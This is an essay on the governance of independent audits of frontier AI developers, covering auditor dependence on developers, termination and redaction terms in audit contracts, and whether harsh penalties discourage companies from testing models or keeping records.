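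An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the developer. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no compensation for this work, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have provided access and free use of their models. Developers can withdraw both. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

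This kind of pressure can affect a report without any threat. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Their candid account suggests that auditors who depend on developers' invitations can't fully ignore how a report might affect the next one.

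Industry guidance leaves the main decisions with developers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This is a poor basis for an inventory audit, because the company could end the engagement just as the auditor became suspicious, though it may be an efficient way to get advice on a test.

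The contract should therefore run for a fixed term and require a stated reason for ending it early. The auditor should also be free to publish the fact that the audit ended and any unresolved requests, so that an AI developer could still end the audit, but not in secret. American securities rules similarly require a listed company that changes its auditor to announce this within four business days and disclose certain disagreements.

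### Who can block the report

METR has defended OpenAI's right to block conclusions in the GPT-5.6 Sol report that relied on non-public information. It argued that developers will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that it is reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was reviewing the report for confidentiality and wasn't approving conclusions about safety. It also wanted to try new kinds of evaluation without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship.

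That is a good defence of an experiment, but it works less well for an inventory audit, whose most important finding would be that the company has a model it didn't list. That finding would nearly always rest on non-public information, so the company could use the same right to suppress it. An informal understanding would offer little protection with so much at stake.

METR has had better terms for other work, both before and after that evaluation. The companies in its earlier pilot had no right to approve its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, although METR says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. In its November work on Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it could disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's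 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Terms like these aren't yet standard. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, although both had publicly supported independent publication in September. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports and that it redacts only confidential information. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports is a problem for an inventory auditor, who would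 probably be new to the company at the first and most revealing audit.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving the company a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The paper also proposes that serious or unresolved concerns go to the company's board or another oversight body. For an inventory, the contract should also bar the company from redacting the type of opinion, the number of unresolved gaps or the fact that it refused access.

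### Would harsh penalties lead to fewer records?

A company that faces heavy penalties for incomplete lists may decide to learn and record less about its own models. It could delete logs sooner, discuss projects by phone or avoid tests that might produce an alarming score, so the audit would reduce the evidence available.

Economic theory supports part of this objection. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) examines what happens when a company must pay to gather evidence before deciding whether to reveal it. If silence always looks bad, the company expects to have to reveal whatever it finds, which can discourage it from looking. The side receiving the information may therefore do better when disclosure has some cost. Letting outsiders watch the evidence-gathering can also backfire, because the company can then openly commit to gathering less. However, the analysis assumes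 that the company can't hide or falsify evidence, which is what an inventory auditor worries about.

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) cites theoretical work by Emeric Henry showing that a company may do extra research when outsiders can't see how much it has done, because it expects them to suspect that it is reporting only the good results. This helps less when an auditor has full access to evaluation logs and can see how many tests the company ran.

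Engineers need job logs to find faults, finance staff need bills, and nobody can use a model without storing its weights. A company that stopped keeping these records would damage its own work, so most of the evidence that a model exists should survive. Capability tests are easier to skip, because a company can often run a model without testing it for dangerous abilities.

The auditor can also discourage Alder from skipping tests or deleting records. If Alder answers "not tested" for a dangerous ability, the auditor can run the test at Alder's expense or assume, until someone runs it, that the model is at least as capable as its parent. The contract can set minimum periods for keeping logs and treat early deletion as a breach, even if nothing shows that a model is missing. SB 53 sets a small precedent by requiring developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted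 information for five years.

Finally, the penalty should be for false statements, not for bad test results. A company that tests a model, gets a frightening score and reports it should be better off than one that never tested its model. If listing a dangerous model brings the same punishment as hiding one, the company has little reason to keep the record or hand it over.
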